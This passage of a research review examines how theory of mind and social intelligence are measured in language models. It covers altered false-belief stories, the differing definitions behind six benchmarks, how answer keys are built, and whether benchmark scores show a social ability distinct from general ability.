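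In this follow-up, the right answer was always that the speaker did not know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories, in which the speaker's remark suggested ignorance, knowledge, or neither. They gave these to the models and to 900 people.

People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all changed their answers depending on what the remark suggested about the speaker's knowledge. LLaMA2-70B gave similar answers whether the remark suggested that the speaker knew or gave no hint either way, so its excellent faux pas score had probably come from a tendency to assume ignorance. The models that could make the inference had therefore scored lowest on the original test, while the one that scored highest may not have been making it.

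### Missing ability or misread story?

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not matter to anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues gave similar altered stories to 757 people, who failed half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly on them, as in the earlier studies. Failing an altered story therefore does not by itself show that a model lacks a theory of mind, since nobody would conclude that these people lack one.

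Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the exact step where models go wrong. In their stories, a woman is delighted to find a transparent container of one food labelled as another, such as ice cream labelled "jam", and the model must say which food she loves eating. The researchers spelled out one more step of the reasoning in each new version.

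| What the story says | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She also recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| She also visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She also recognizes what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that models fail because they do not understand the word. Performance improved greatly when the story stated that the woman recognized the contents. Stating that she recognized the label helped much less, so the improvement did not come just from adding a sentence. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent even with the most helpful wording.

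Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacked the common-sense inference that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognize what is in it. But working out what people know from what they can see is part of theory of mind, and by the age of two most children understand something about what others can see. Once the story says that the woman recognizes the ice cream, the model has little left to infer about her mind.

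But GPT-4 usually answered correctly in Kosinski's control story in which Sam opens the bag and looks inside. It could connect seeing with believing when the story said that Sam looked. Together, these results suggest that GPT-4 could make the inference but often failed to do so when a familiar plot pointed to a different answer. This weakness matters because people seldom say what they have noticed. For example, a model that helps a manager write to an employee may have to work out that the employee was copied into an earlier email and already knows about a budget cut.

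Success on an altered story is also harder to interpret now than it was in 2023. Ullman predicted that later models would learn from any alterations that researchers published. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), proposed using transparent containers to detect models trained specifically on false-belief tasks. By then, Ullman's transparent bag had been public for more than two years, so a newer model could pass because it had learned that story too. The letter also suggested using tasks with a completely different structure from those in the published literature, which was a more promising idea.

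The altered-story scores above come from models released in 2022 and 2023, and later models are far more capable. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) found that the stronger commercial models scored at or sometimes above the human average on standard theory-of-mind tests. Small models can still be sensitive to wording. Rivière and colleagues found in 2026 that the word "thinks" made Olmo2 13B, a small open model, more likely to attribute a false belief to a character, even when the character had seen the object move.

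A high average can also hide failures on particular kinds of question. Shapira and colleagues recommend pairing each hard question with an easy one and giving credit only if the model answers both correctly. Where pairing is difficult, they suggest scoring each type of question separately and looking at the lowest score. On ToMi, this would have highlighted GPT-3.5's 46 per cent on false beliefs instead of its 70 per cent overall.

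## What current benchmarks say they measure

Most early theory-of-mind tests for language models used stories about a hidden object or a misleading label. Newer benchmarks also cover hints, insults, office disputes and awkward messages, and some are presented as measures of social intelligence as a whole. In 1960 Lee Cronbach complained that fifty years of research had left social intelligence undefined. Current benchmarks usually come with a definition, but the definitions differ, and a benchmark's tasks often cover only part of its definition.

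### Six benchmarks and their definitions

Three of the benchmarks compared here test theory of mind. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to write stories about people moving objects. Its hardest questions ask where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks an object is. The characters in *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also have preferences and motives. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 questions for *ToMBench*. Of these, 2,470 belong to eight kinds of psychological task, including false beliefs, hints, Strange Stories and faux pas, and the rest test 12 abilities that those tasks do not cover.

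The other three test social intelligence. In *SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model plays the main character in a branching script and chooses what to say at each turning point. *SI-Bench* (Huang, Zhao and Gao, 2025) has models reply to difficult messages from a Chinese social networking app. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has them rank three responses to a situation from best to worst.

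| Benchmark | Stated construct | Tasks | Source of the answer key | What the tasks leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Reasoning about others' mental states, such as intentions and beliefs | Saying where people think an object is | A program that follows stated assumptions | Intentions |
| OpenToM | Understanding and keeping track of others' mental states | Questions about where an object is, how accessible it is, and how a character regards the person who moved it | Logical rules for some questions, human annotators for others | Most states other than beliefs and attitudes |
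| ToMBench | Attributing beliefs, intents, desires, emotions and knowledge to oneself and others | Multiple-choice questions about short stories | The benchmark's makers, after discussion | Attributing mental states to oneself |
| SocialEval | Understanding and managing human behaviour to act wisely in social interactions | Choosing lines in 153 scripts and recognizing 32 interpersonal abilities | Screenwriters, with checks by inspectors | Managing people whose reactions are not scripted |
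| SI-Bench | Understanding others and acting wisely in human relations | Interpreting a message and writing one reply | The average rating of three graduate students | Anything that happens after the reply |
| NICE | Understanding, integrating into and adapting to social environments | Ranking responses in 137 questions | Researchers trained in psychology, with checks by 12 evaluators | Integrating and adapting over time |

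Two of the six benchmark papers borrow from Edward Thorndike's 1920 definition of social intelligence. Huang and colleagues repeat his phrase about acting wisely in human relations, and SocialEval paraphrases the whole definition. Qi and colleagues cite Thorndike but use their own wording, which doesn't mention managing people. The three theory-of-mind papers cite Premack and Woodruff instead.

The three definitions of theory of mind are fairly similar, since all concern other people's mental states, but the benchmarks differ more in which states they test. Hi-ToM's definition mentions intentions, but all its questions are about the location of an object. ToMBench starts from a framework with seven kinds of ability and drops perception because it requires visual cues.

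Researchers can disagree about what an existing benchmark covers. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenToM as a test of intentions and beliefs but not emotions. Yet none of OpenToM's three question types is directly about intentions, and one is about whether a character would approve of what someone did.

Definitions of social intelligence vary more. Wang and colleagues include inferring mental states, behaving appropriately and staying in character. The last is not part of Thorndike's definition and can conflict with behaving appropriately. For example, a model playing a rude customer can rarely give a reply that is both in character and considerate. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (2024) instead divides social intelligence into six competencies and places theory of mind under "social creativity".

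*The Social Gaze of LLMs* (2025), a literature review that quotes both Thorndike and Philip Vernon, calls social intelligence in AI "fragmented and inconsistently defined". Attempts to fix this have added more definitions. In 2026, Wang and colleagues announced the first systematic and comprehensive definition of social intelligence for language models, and Qi and colleagues announced the first such benchmark for diagnosing it. The same year, *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) offered what it called the first formal definition of machine theory of mind.

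In the 1920s and 1930s, psychologists could not agree whether social intelligence meant understanding people, getting along with them, or both. Current benchmarks differ in similar ways, mainly in how they define social intelligence, and a model's developer can choose between them.

### Definitions in 445 benchmarks

Unclear definitions are common across AI research. Bean and colleagues selected 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark for language models, from a pool of 46,114 published up to 2024 at six leading AI conferences. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those papers.

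Most of the benchmarks (78.2 per cent) came with a definition of what they were meant to measure. The reviewers classed 47.8 per cent of those definitions as contested, because the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The exact percentage depends on the reviewers' judgment, and when two of them assessed the same paper, their agreement was moderate, averaging .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

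Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader may mistake a small difference between models for a real one. On NICE, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.6. The test has 137 questions, so this gap is less than one question is worth. Qi and colleagues report a 95 per cent interval for Gemini of about 72 to 85 per cent.

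A benchmark paper can overstate its results even when it reports statistical tests. Qi and colleagues found that models averaged 75.1 per cent and people 70.4, and reported the difference as highly significant. They compared 14 people with 15 sets of model answers, but those sets came from only five models, each run three times on settings meant to keep its answers nearly the same. Repeating a model's run gives little information about how other models would do. If each model counts once, the average difference is the same but the evidence for it is considerably weaker.

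### Matching people's answers or how they reach them

A definition can name the right ability without specifying what a model must do to have it. Hu and colleagues argue that this is a major reason researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models. Some researchers ask whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as people do, which Hu and colleagues call behaviour-matching. Others ask whether it infers that state by the same process, which Hu and colleagues call computation-matching.

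A machine that has memorized the answers to multiplication questions matches people's behaviour but not their computation. Hu and colleagues also imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a dot on its forehead after seeing its reflection, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognizes itself.

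The choice between the two standards changes what a result means:

| Result | If the aim is to match behaviour | If the aim is to match computation |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers standard stories as people do | Pass | Undecided, since it may have learned the answers another way |
| The model fails altered stories that people pass | Fail on those stories | Evidence of a different process |
| The model fails altered stories that people also fail | Pass, if the errors match | Undecided |
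| The model answers correctly where people make mistakes | A mismatch, though benchmarks reward it | Evidence of a different process |

The dispute that followed Michal Kosinski's 2023 study arose partly because he and Tomer Ullman applied different standards, so both could be right. Kosinski emphasized how many false-belief tasks GPT-4 solved, while Ullman used altered stories to argue that such models were not reasoning as people do.

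Both standards are hard to apply. To check whether a model uses the same process as people, researchers need to know what that process is, and psychologists disagree about it. People may reason backwards from an action using a theory of how minds work, imagine what they would do themselves, or link visible cues directly to mental states. If people mostly use cues, a model that does the same is closer to human theory of mind than its critics think.

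Matching behaviour is easier to check, but it gives less reason to expect success in new situations, especially if the model has already learned the published test questions. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* cites research suggesting that models can solve current benchmarks without explicitly simulating mental states, which the tests were designed to detect.

This may not matter for some purposes. A company that wants to sort routine complaints by how upset the customer is needs a model that is accurate on routine complaints. If the company also wants the model to calm customers in untested situations, it needs some evidence about why the model succeeds.

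### Writing the assumptions on a card

Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026), in *Theory Trace Card*, propose that every benchmark of a social ability should come with a short form stating its assumptions. The form has four parts. Researchers can also fill one in for an older study, as Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues did for Kosinski's:

| Part of the card | Entry for Kosinski's study, in brief |
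|---|---|
| Theory | Theory of mind, which includes tracking beliefs and tracking emotions |
| Components exercised | Tracking beliefs |
| Task and scoring | Short false-belief stories with true-belief controls and reversed versions; a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a set correctly |
| Inference and limitations | Success supports a claim about tracking beliefs; the stories are short, leave out cues such as gaze, and may be culturally biased |

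The card shows that the study tested only one of the theory's two components, so even a perfect score would not measure how well a model tracks emotions. Kosinski's paper does not list the components, so Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had to supply them. Someone with a different theory might have listed others. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues consider such differences useful because they reveal a hidden disagreement.

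A card for the George Washington test would have exposed a larger gap, between getting along with others and underlining printed answers.

But a completed card is not evidence that its claims are true. The card for Kosinski's study lists success as support for a claim about tracking beliefs, which Ullman disputed, and omits the altered stories. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend using the card alongside other checks, such as stress tests.

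### Who decides the right answer?

A definition is also incomplete without a rule for scoring answers. One of Hi-ToM's explicit rules is that people believe a claim about an object's location if the speaker left the room after they did. In one story, Emma leaves first, and Aiden, who leaves later, claims that the pear is in a blue drawer. According to the answer key, Emma believes him. A real person in Emma's place might know that Aiden often lies, but the answer is fair because the model receives the list of assumptions with the story. However, this also lets the model answer by applying a stated rule about trust instead of judging whether someone would trust Aiden.

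Other answers depend on social norms. In an OpenToM story, Amy moves a rubber duck from a bucket to her backpack while Sam secretly watches. The model must say how the duck's accessibility changes from Sam's point of view. The correct answer is "less accessible", because people should not take things from someone else's backpack without permission. In a family that shares everything, that answer might be wrong.

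Xu and colleagues had three annotators independently answer a sample of the questions and measured their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was about .99 for questions about location, but .77 to .86 for the set that includes questions about accessibility.

ToMBench reports 99.4 per cent agreement on its answers, but only after its makers discussed and revised the questions they disagreed about. Twenty graduate students who had not taken part in those discussions matched the key about 85 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were probably careless mistakes, but others may have been reasonable readings that the makers had persuaded one another to abandon.

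For Social Arena, at least three annotators compare two models' responses, and the majority decides which is better. If all three disagree, Wang and colleagues discard the comparison. This makes the remaining judgments more reliable, but it removes cases where people see a situation differently, which often take the most social skill.

A majority key also makes it easier for a model to outscore people. Suppose researchers count the most popular answer to each question as correct, and on average 70 per cent of people choose it. The average person then scores 70 per cent, while a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 100 per cent, even if it understands people no better than the average person does. Language models learn from what people typically write, so they may be especially good at picking the most popular answer.

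Experts can correct a popular mistake, but someone has to choose the experts and decide what they should value. The graduate students who rated replies for SI-Bench had instructions to give top marks to a reply that "proactively takes control of the dialogue" and half marks to a merely defensive one. Someone who sees conversation as cooperation might prefer a reply that lets the other person lead. Real people wrote the messages and knew what they had meant, but the scoring key relies on the raters' judgment instead.

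### Chatbots and a test for teamwork

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) uses a situational judgment test with an unusually large panel of experts. The test describes 12 difficult situations about teamwork, and people choose the best and worst ways to handle each one. In one situation, two colleagues are having a heated but factual argument over how to do a shared task. The options are to ask an uninvolved colleague to mediate, postpone the discussion, refute the other person's arguments until they give in, or insist on one's own solution.

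The test's developers asked 109 experts, with an average of about 16 years as team development consultants, to rate how effective each option was. The highest-rated option became the best answer and the lowest-rated one the worst. Test-takers earn a point for each correct choice and lose one for choosing the best option as worst or the worst as best, so scores range from −24 to 24. The answer key was not public, so the chatbots probably had not learned it.

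Mittelstädt and colleagues gave the test ten times to each of five chatbots and compared their scores with those of 276 pilot applicants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 points and the applicants 14.2. Two other chatbots also scored significantly higher than the applicants, while ChatGPT and Gemini scored about the same. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports a larger gap, with six models averaging 81 per cent on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 per cent for people in the tests' original studies.

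Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that a high score on the teamwork test means agreement with Western experts. The answer key combines the ratings of 109 people, so even an individual consultant would probably disagree with it sometimes. A chatbot that has learned typical workplace advice could come closer to the panel's average opinion than most individuals do. This would make it a useful adviser in similar workplaces, but it would not show that it understands colleagues better than people do.

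The chatbots' ratings of the options partly support this interpretation. They correlated .81 on average with the experts' ratings but .90 with one another. Some of the chatbots used related models, but the ratings from Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, still correlated .92. The chatbots seem to rate teamwork by a similar standard, which is close to the experts' but not identical.

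In one situation, 59 per cent of the applicants chose the experts' best option, but none of the chatbots did in any of their 50 attempts. Their answers count as mistakes whether they all missed something that most applicants noticed or preferred an option that people in another profession or country would consider better.

NICE has a similar case, about how to behave at a first meeting. Everyone agreed on the best response, and the key ranks "bowing at 180 degrees" last. Ten of the 14 human participants also ranked it last, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked it second. GPT-5.5's stated reason was that the bow was polite, while one participant found it absurd. The key seems right here, since nobody greets a stranger with a bow that deep. But four people disagreed with it, and an error about an impossible bow may not predict errors about ordinary manners.

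### When a loose definition is good enough

Researchers can reply that loose definitions are normal early in a science. Bean and colleagues say the evaluation of language models is in its early stages, and Hu and colleagues note that cognitive scientists also disagree about what it means to have a theory of mind. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists could say exactly what anxiety is only once they knew the laws that govern it.

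People's scores on situational judgment tests are related to both personality and cognitive ability, so it is not clear that the tests measure one social skill. But the scores also predict job performance, which makes them useful to employers even before anyone settles what the tests measure. Mittelstädt and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether the scores predict anything similar about chatbots.

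The reply is weaker for a benchmark that has not been compared with any outcome outside the test. The George Washington test also began with a loose definition, and time alone did not improve that definition. New editions were still appearing almost thirty years later, and the test kept its broad name after research had cast doubt on what it measured.

Benchmark developers can avoid overstating results by describing only what the tasks test. "Usually agrees with Western consultants about workplace conflicts" sounds less impressive than "socially intelligent", but a manager deciding whether to use a chatbot for advice would learn more from it.

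## Whether benchmark scores separate social from general ability

A benchmark's scores may add little information beyond other tests, even if its makers describe its tasks accurately. This was the main objection to the George Washington test, whose scores correlated .54 with one intelligence test and up to .70 with others. To check a theory-of-mind benchmark for this problem, researchers would give it to many language models along with other tests, and see whether its scores correlate more strongly with those from other theory-of-mind benchmarks than with those from tests of mathematics or general knowledge.

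### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made an unusually broad check of this kind, testing 53 models from 31 families (groups of related models from one developer, such as Llama 3) on 56 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by concept. Seventeen tested capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested aspects of safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

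The main analysis excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely outscored the median one, so the scores could not rank the models reliably. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model followed the answer format. One of these required one-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings. If reasoning and knowledge are distinct, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but on average they did not. Excluding summarization, which was distinct, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they were meant to measure the same concept.

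A second analysis used the answers to individual questions, which were available in a suitable form for 37 benchmarks. It relied on item response theory, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues first estimated a single ability for each model that covered both, then a separate ability for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. They held back a fifth of the answers and measured how well each approach predicted them, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict the answers noticeably better.

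| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from using separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two tests of knowledge | .002 |
| Two tests of reasoning | .016 |
| One of knowledge, one of reasoning | .011 |
| Two tests of refusing harmful requests | .021 |
| Two tests of not refusing harmless requests | .010 |
| One of each kind of refusal test | .062 |

Separating knowledge from reasoning helped less than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The last row shows that the method can detect a difference, but an easy one, because models that score well on one kind of refusal test tend to score badly on the other. The method might miss a subtler difference, such as the one between following an argument and following what a character believes.

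### The effect of a shared format

Desai and colleagues also compared the effects of a shared concept and a shared scoring format, using benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a set answer, and free answers that another language model judges. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of .275 and .138. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a model or not, the coefficients were .526 for format and −.058 for concept.

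The second pair of figures is hard to interpret because every benchmark in this comparison that used a model as judge tested refusal, so any two that shared this format also shared a concept. The one multiple-choice test of refusal is more informative. Its rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests.

Benchmarks that score gender bias and racial bias separately provide cleaner evidence. The correlation between a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark was, on average, .72 higher than the correlation between two gender scores from different benchmarks. Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in the 1934 data on schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty.

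None of the 56 benchmarks tests theory of mind or social reasoning, so these results apply to such tests only by analogy. The nearest are tests of bias, ethics and privacy. In one item from BBQ, a test of bias, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives too little information to tell. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A theory-of-mind question, such as where Sally will look for her marble, could have the same weakness, since a model may get it wrong by losing track of the story.

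### A general factor and the size of models

Rankings on different benchmarks are similar partly because some models are better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues did not control for this general ability in their correlations, but they suggest that later studies should. Other researchers have estimated how large it is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of .82. They remained positive after the researchers controlled for models improving over time.

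An average correlation of .82 is higher than any reported between the George Washington test and verbal intelligence. If a high correlation with other abilities disqualified a test, it would also disqualify benchmarks of mathematics and programming.

Narrower abilities can exist alongside a strong general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removed the general factor from five benchmarks and found that a test of hard mathematics still correlated .59 with a test of advanced science, and a test of simpler mathematics still correlated .53 with a test of programming. If social reasoning is distinct, theory-of-mind benchmarks should also correlate with one another after the general factor is removed. The paper's correlations are uncertain, though, because they come from only 19 models and because removing a general factor from so few tests distorts the correlations that remain.

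Much of this general factor may only reflect the size of the models, as Kearns warns. Psychologists' factor models include test scores and hidden abilities but not size. Computer scientists' scaling laws predict scores from size but make no allowance for measurement error, such as wrongly marked answers. Kearns combined the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", which has two parts:

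ability = effect of size + other influences

score = loading × ability + error

Kearns fitted this combined model to results from the public OpenLLM Leaderboard. The dominant factor that had been a proxy for model size disappeared, and the model predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than the existing scaling-law method. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether theory-of-mind scores still correlate with each other after accounting for size.

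Partial correlation is a simpler way to allow for size. If a theory-of-mind benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlate .75 across models, and each correlates .80 with size, the correlation among models of equal size would be only .31.

The original .75 may still reflect real differences in ability, with larger models better at both tasks, just as older children do better at both arithmetic and false-belief stories. Comparing children of the same age can show whether the two abilities are separate, but it doesn't rule out that both improve with age.

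Model size also leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave false-belief stories to 41 open models. Together, a model's size, the amount of text it was trained on and whether it had extra training to follow instructions accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Only size had a statistically significant effect, with each tenfold increase adding about 8 percentage points. But the most accurate model had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values that determine size), and it beat a model from the same family with 32 billion. Some of the unexplained variation is probably chance, since the models averaged only 56.4 per cent on questions with two possible answers.

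### How strongly should social ability and reasoning correlate?

A correlation counts for or against a benchmark only if researchers have some idea what to expect. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, proposes that they write down their expectations before designing the benchmark. "Nomological network" is Cronbach and Meehl's term for a map of how a construct should relate to other constructs and to things researchers can observe.

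Under the proposal, researchers first draw the network, listing the tasks that make up an ability and the other abilities it should or should not correlate with. They then build and check a benchmark for each task. Next, they combine the task scores into ability scores and compare the correlations between those scores across many models with the ones they expected. If these differ, they revise either the benchmarks or the network.

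For reasoning, the tasks might include continuing a number sequence and solving a logic puzzle, and the network might predict a positive correlation with working memory. Such predictions are easier to test on models than on people, because a model can take dozens of tests without getting tired or dropping out.

The proposal would make it harder to explain away an awkward result afterwards. But one of Freiesleben's own predictions is doubtful. In his example, reasoning should not correlate with emotional intelligence, and he also says social intelligence should be unrelated to reasoning.

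Human abilities seldom follow this pattern, as defenders of the George Washington test pointed out. Freiesleben bases the example on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which organizes human abilities under a general factor, and acknowledges that the theory predicts correlations between broad abilities. A social ability could be an exception, but anyone who claims it is must argue for it.

Millière and Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), describe human theory of mind as dissociable from general intelligence, meaning that people can have one without the other. This could be used to argue that the two should be scored separately, but dissociable abilities can still correlate, just as height and weight correlate although some tall people are light.

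Expecting zero correlation is even less realistic for language models. In the study of 156 models, every benchmark loaded above .76 on the general factor. A social benchmark that loaded .70 would correlate at least .53 with each of the others because of the general factor alone. One that correlated with none of them would more likely have a fault, such as unreliable scores, than measure a purely social ability.

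Campbell and Fiske's comparison is a better test because it does not require any correlation to be zero. Suppose two theory-of-mind benchmarks with different formats correlate .85 with each other and .70 with reasoning benchmarks. That would be some evidence of a distinct ability, even though .70 equals the highest correlation that critics cited against the George Washington test.

### What researchers have compared so far

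The closest parallel to the George Washington test's .54 is a much higher correlation that *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) presents as a strength. In each of its 60 questions, a model reads a tense dialogue and rates how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions. In one dialogue, Cecilia accuses an art critic, Brandon, of dissecting art like a corpse, and the model must rate how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive he feels. Scores correlated .97 with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, which means the two share 94 per cent of their variance.

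Paech had expected a close relation because language models have similar designs and learn from similar text, so their emotional and general abilities should improve together, even if people's do not. Paech also listed agreement with general benchmarks as a desirable feature of a new one. Such agreement is useful for estimating overall ability quickly, since MMLU has about 14,000 questions. But a score that MMLU predicts almost perfectly is of little use for measuring emotional understanding in particular.

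The correlation of .97 is partly due to the wide range of models, whose EQ-Bench scores ran from 2 for an early model to 63 for a version of GPT-4. A wide range raises correlations, just as the narrow range of Guilford's eleventh graders may have lowered them. If the models had varied only a quarter as much on MMLU, the same underlying relation would have produced a correlation of about .71.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing discriminant validity. They gave 48 open models 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of questions on pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Average scores on the two correlated at .68. Theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than two language tests did, one of grammar and one of whether one sentence follows from another.

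This suggests that theory-of-mind scores reflect more than basic skill with language. However, the researchers controlled for model size only roughly, since their "small" group ran from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and they did not compare the models' scores with a test of general reasoning. Wong and colleagues made such a comparison in people in 1995 and found a warning sign: social perception correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (.67) than with effective social behaviour (.54). Without a similar comparison for the .68 correlation, the same models' pragmatics scores might correlate just as highly with their mathematics scores.

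In 20 of the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues also switched off units that were more active during stories about mental states than during control stories. Across all the models and methods they tried, this lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off inactive units did. But in further tests on some of the models, switching off the same units had a similar effect on entity tracking, which involves remembering what has happened to the objects in a story. Theory-of-mind and pragmatics questions may therefore depend partly on the same ability to keep track of a story, which non-social stories also require.

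*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports discriminant validity for the "psychological reasoning" of four models, but its evidence is less direct than the title may suggest, because the models were given a questionnaire about online shopping. No published study appears to compare several theory-of-mind benchmarks with several tests of general reasoning across many models.

### High scores after a little practice

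Correlations across models also depend on what each model was trained on. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on 3,200 questions about computer-generated stories. Most of the questions came from the program used to generate Hi-ToM and had no more than three layers of belief. The researchers then tested the models on questions with four layers, such as where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks a tangerine is.

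They trained one set of models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and a format with space for reasoning. They fine-tuned another set on the correct answers alone. The table shows accuracy on the four-layer questions, with two larger models for comparison.

| Model | Without this training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 24% | 86% | 88% |
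| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 25% | 89% | 86% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 28% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 29% | 83% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | Not trained | Not trained |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | Not trained | Not trained |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the smaller models' written reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to Hi-ToM became 88 per cent shorter, while its accuracy rose from 41 to 79 per cent. The two smallest models often just repeated the answer. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model designed for long texts kept track of who had seen what. When the researchers gave its reasoning to GPT-4o-mini without the conclusion, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 31 to 77 per cent.

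A model that gives a short response may still have worked through the steps internally, as most adults do with the Sally–Anne story. When the researchers used GPT-4.1 to rate the reasoning, the 3-billion-parameter model even scored higher after its responses became shorter.

Results on other stories are better evidence of a shortcut. After reinforcement learning, the smallest model scored 93 per cent on plain stories from another benchmark, ExploreToM, but only 73 per cent when the stories were in more natural prose. On ToMi, it scored 54 per cent. If it had learned a general method for tracking beliefs, the wording should have mattered less. Fine-tuning carried over better to ToMi, where the score was 78 per cent, but it trained the model only on answers, with no explanation of anyone's beliefs. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these benchmarks by learning rules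 that fit the stories' structure.

The models' scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, stayed about the same after reinforcement learning and fell almost to zero after fine-tuning, perhaps because the models had learned to answer without working through the problems. Including some of these fine-tuned models in a sample would make theory of mind look more independent of general ability. A researcher who did not know about the training could mistake this for evidence of a separate social ability.

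### A study that could separate them

Parts of the missing study already exist. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) suggested giving models a whole set of theory-of-mind tasks to see whether the tasks measure a single construct. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) uses three theory-of-mind benchmarks alongside questions from MMLU. A fuller study would give many models several tests of theory of mind and several of reasoning, with at least two answer formats for each ability.

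The benchmark would also need control stories that have the same structure but do not involve anyone's beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues used one about a printed bus timetable. The bus now leaves an hour later, and the model must say whether the old timetable shows an earlier or a later time. The timetable is out of date, just as Sally's belief is.

| Comparison | Result that would favour a distinct social ability |
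|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind tests in different formats | They correlate more strongly with each other than with reasoning tests in the same format |
| Belief stories and timetable stories | Belief stories correlate more strongly with other theory-of-mind tests than with timetable stories |
| Models of similar size | The same differences remain |
| Models before and after practice on one kind of story | Scores also rise on theory-of-mind tests with a different structure, but not on reasoning tests |

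Finding enough unrelated models would be difficult. With 50 of them, a correlation of .80 would have a 95 per cent interval of about .67 to .88. But models from the same family often share training data and design, so 50 models might provide only as much information as 20 unrelated ones. The interval would then be about .55 to .92, which is too wide to distinguish .80 from .70 reliably. Desai and colleagues accounted for this overlap by treating families rather than single models as the units when they estimated uncertainty.

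The tests would also have to be hard enough for models' scores to differ. The three models that Strachan and colleagues tested were all nearly perfect on false-belief stories, and scores with so little variation cannot correlate strongly with anything. A test that is too easy can therefore seem to measure something separate from general ability.

A low correlation can also come from a fault in the scoring. For example, LLaMA2-70B's high score on the faux pas test was independent of general ability, but it probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance.

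### Real without being separate

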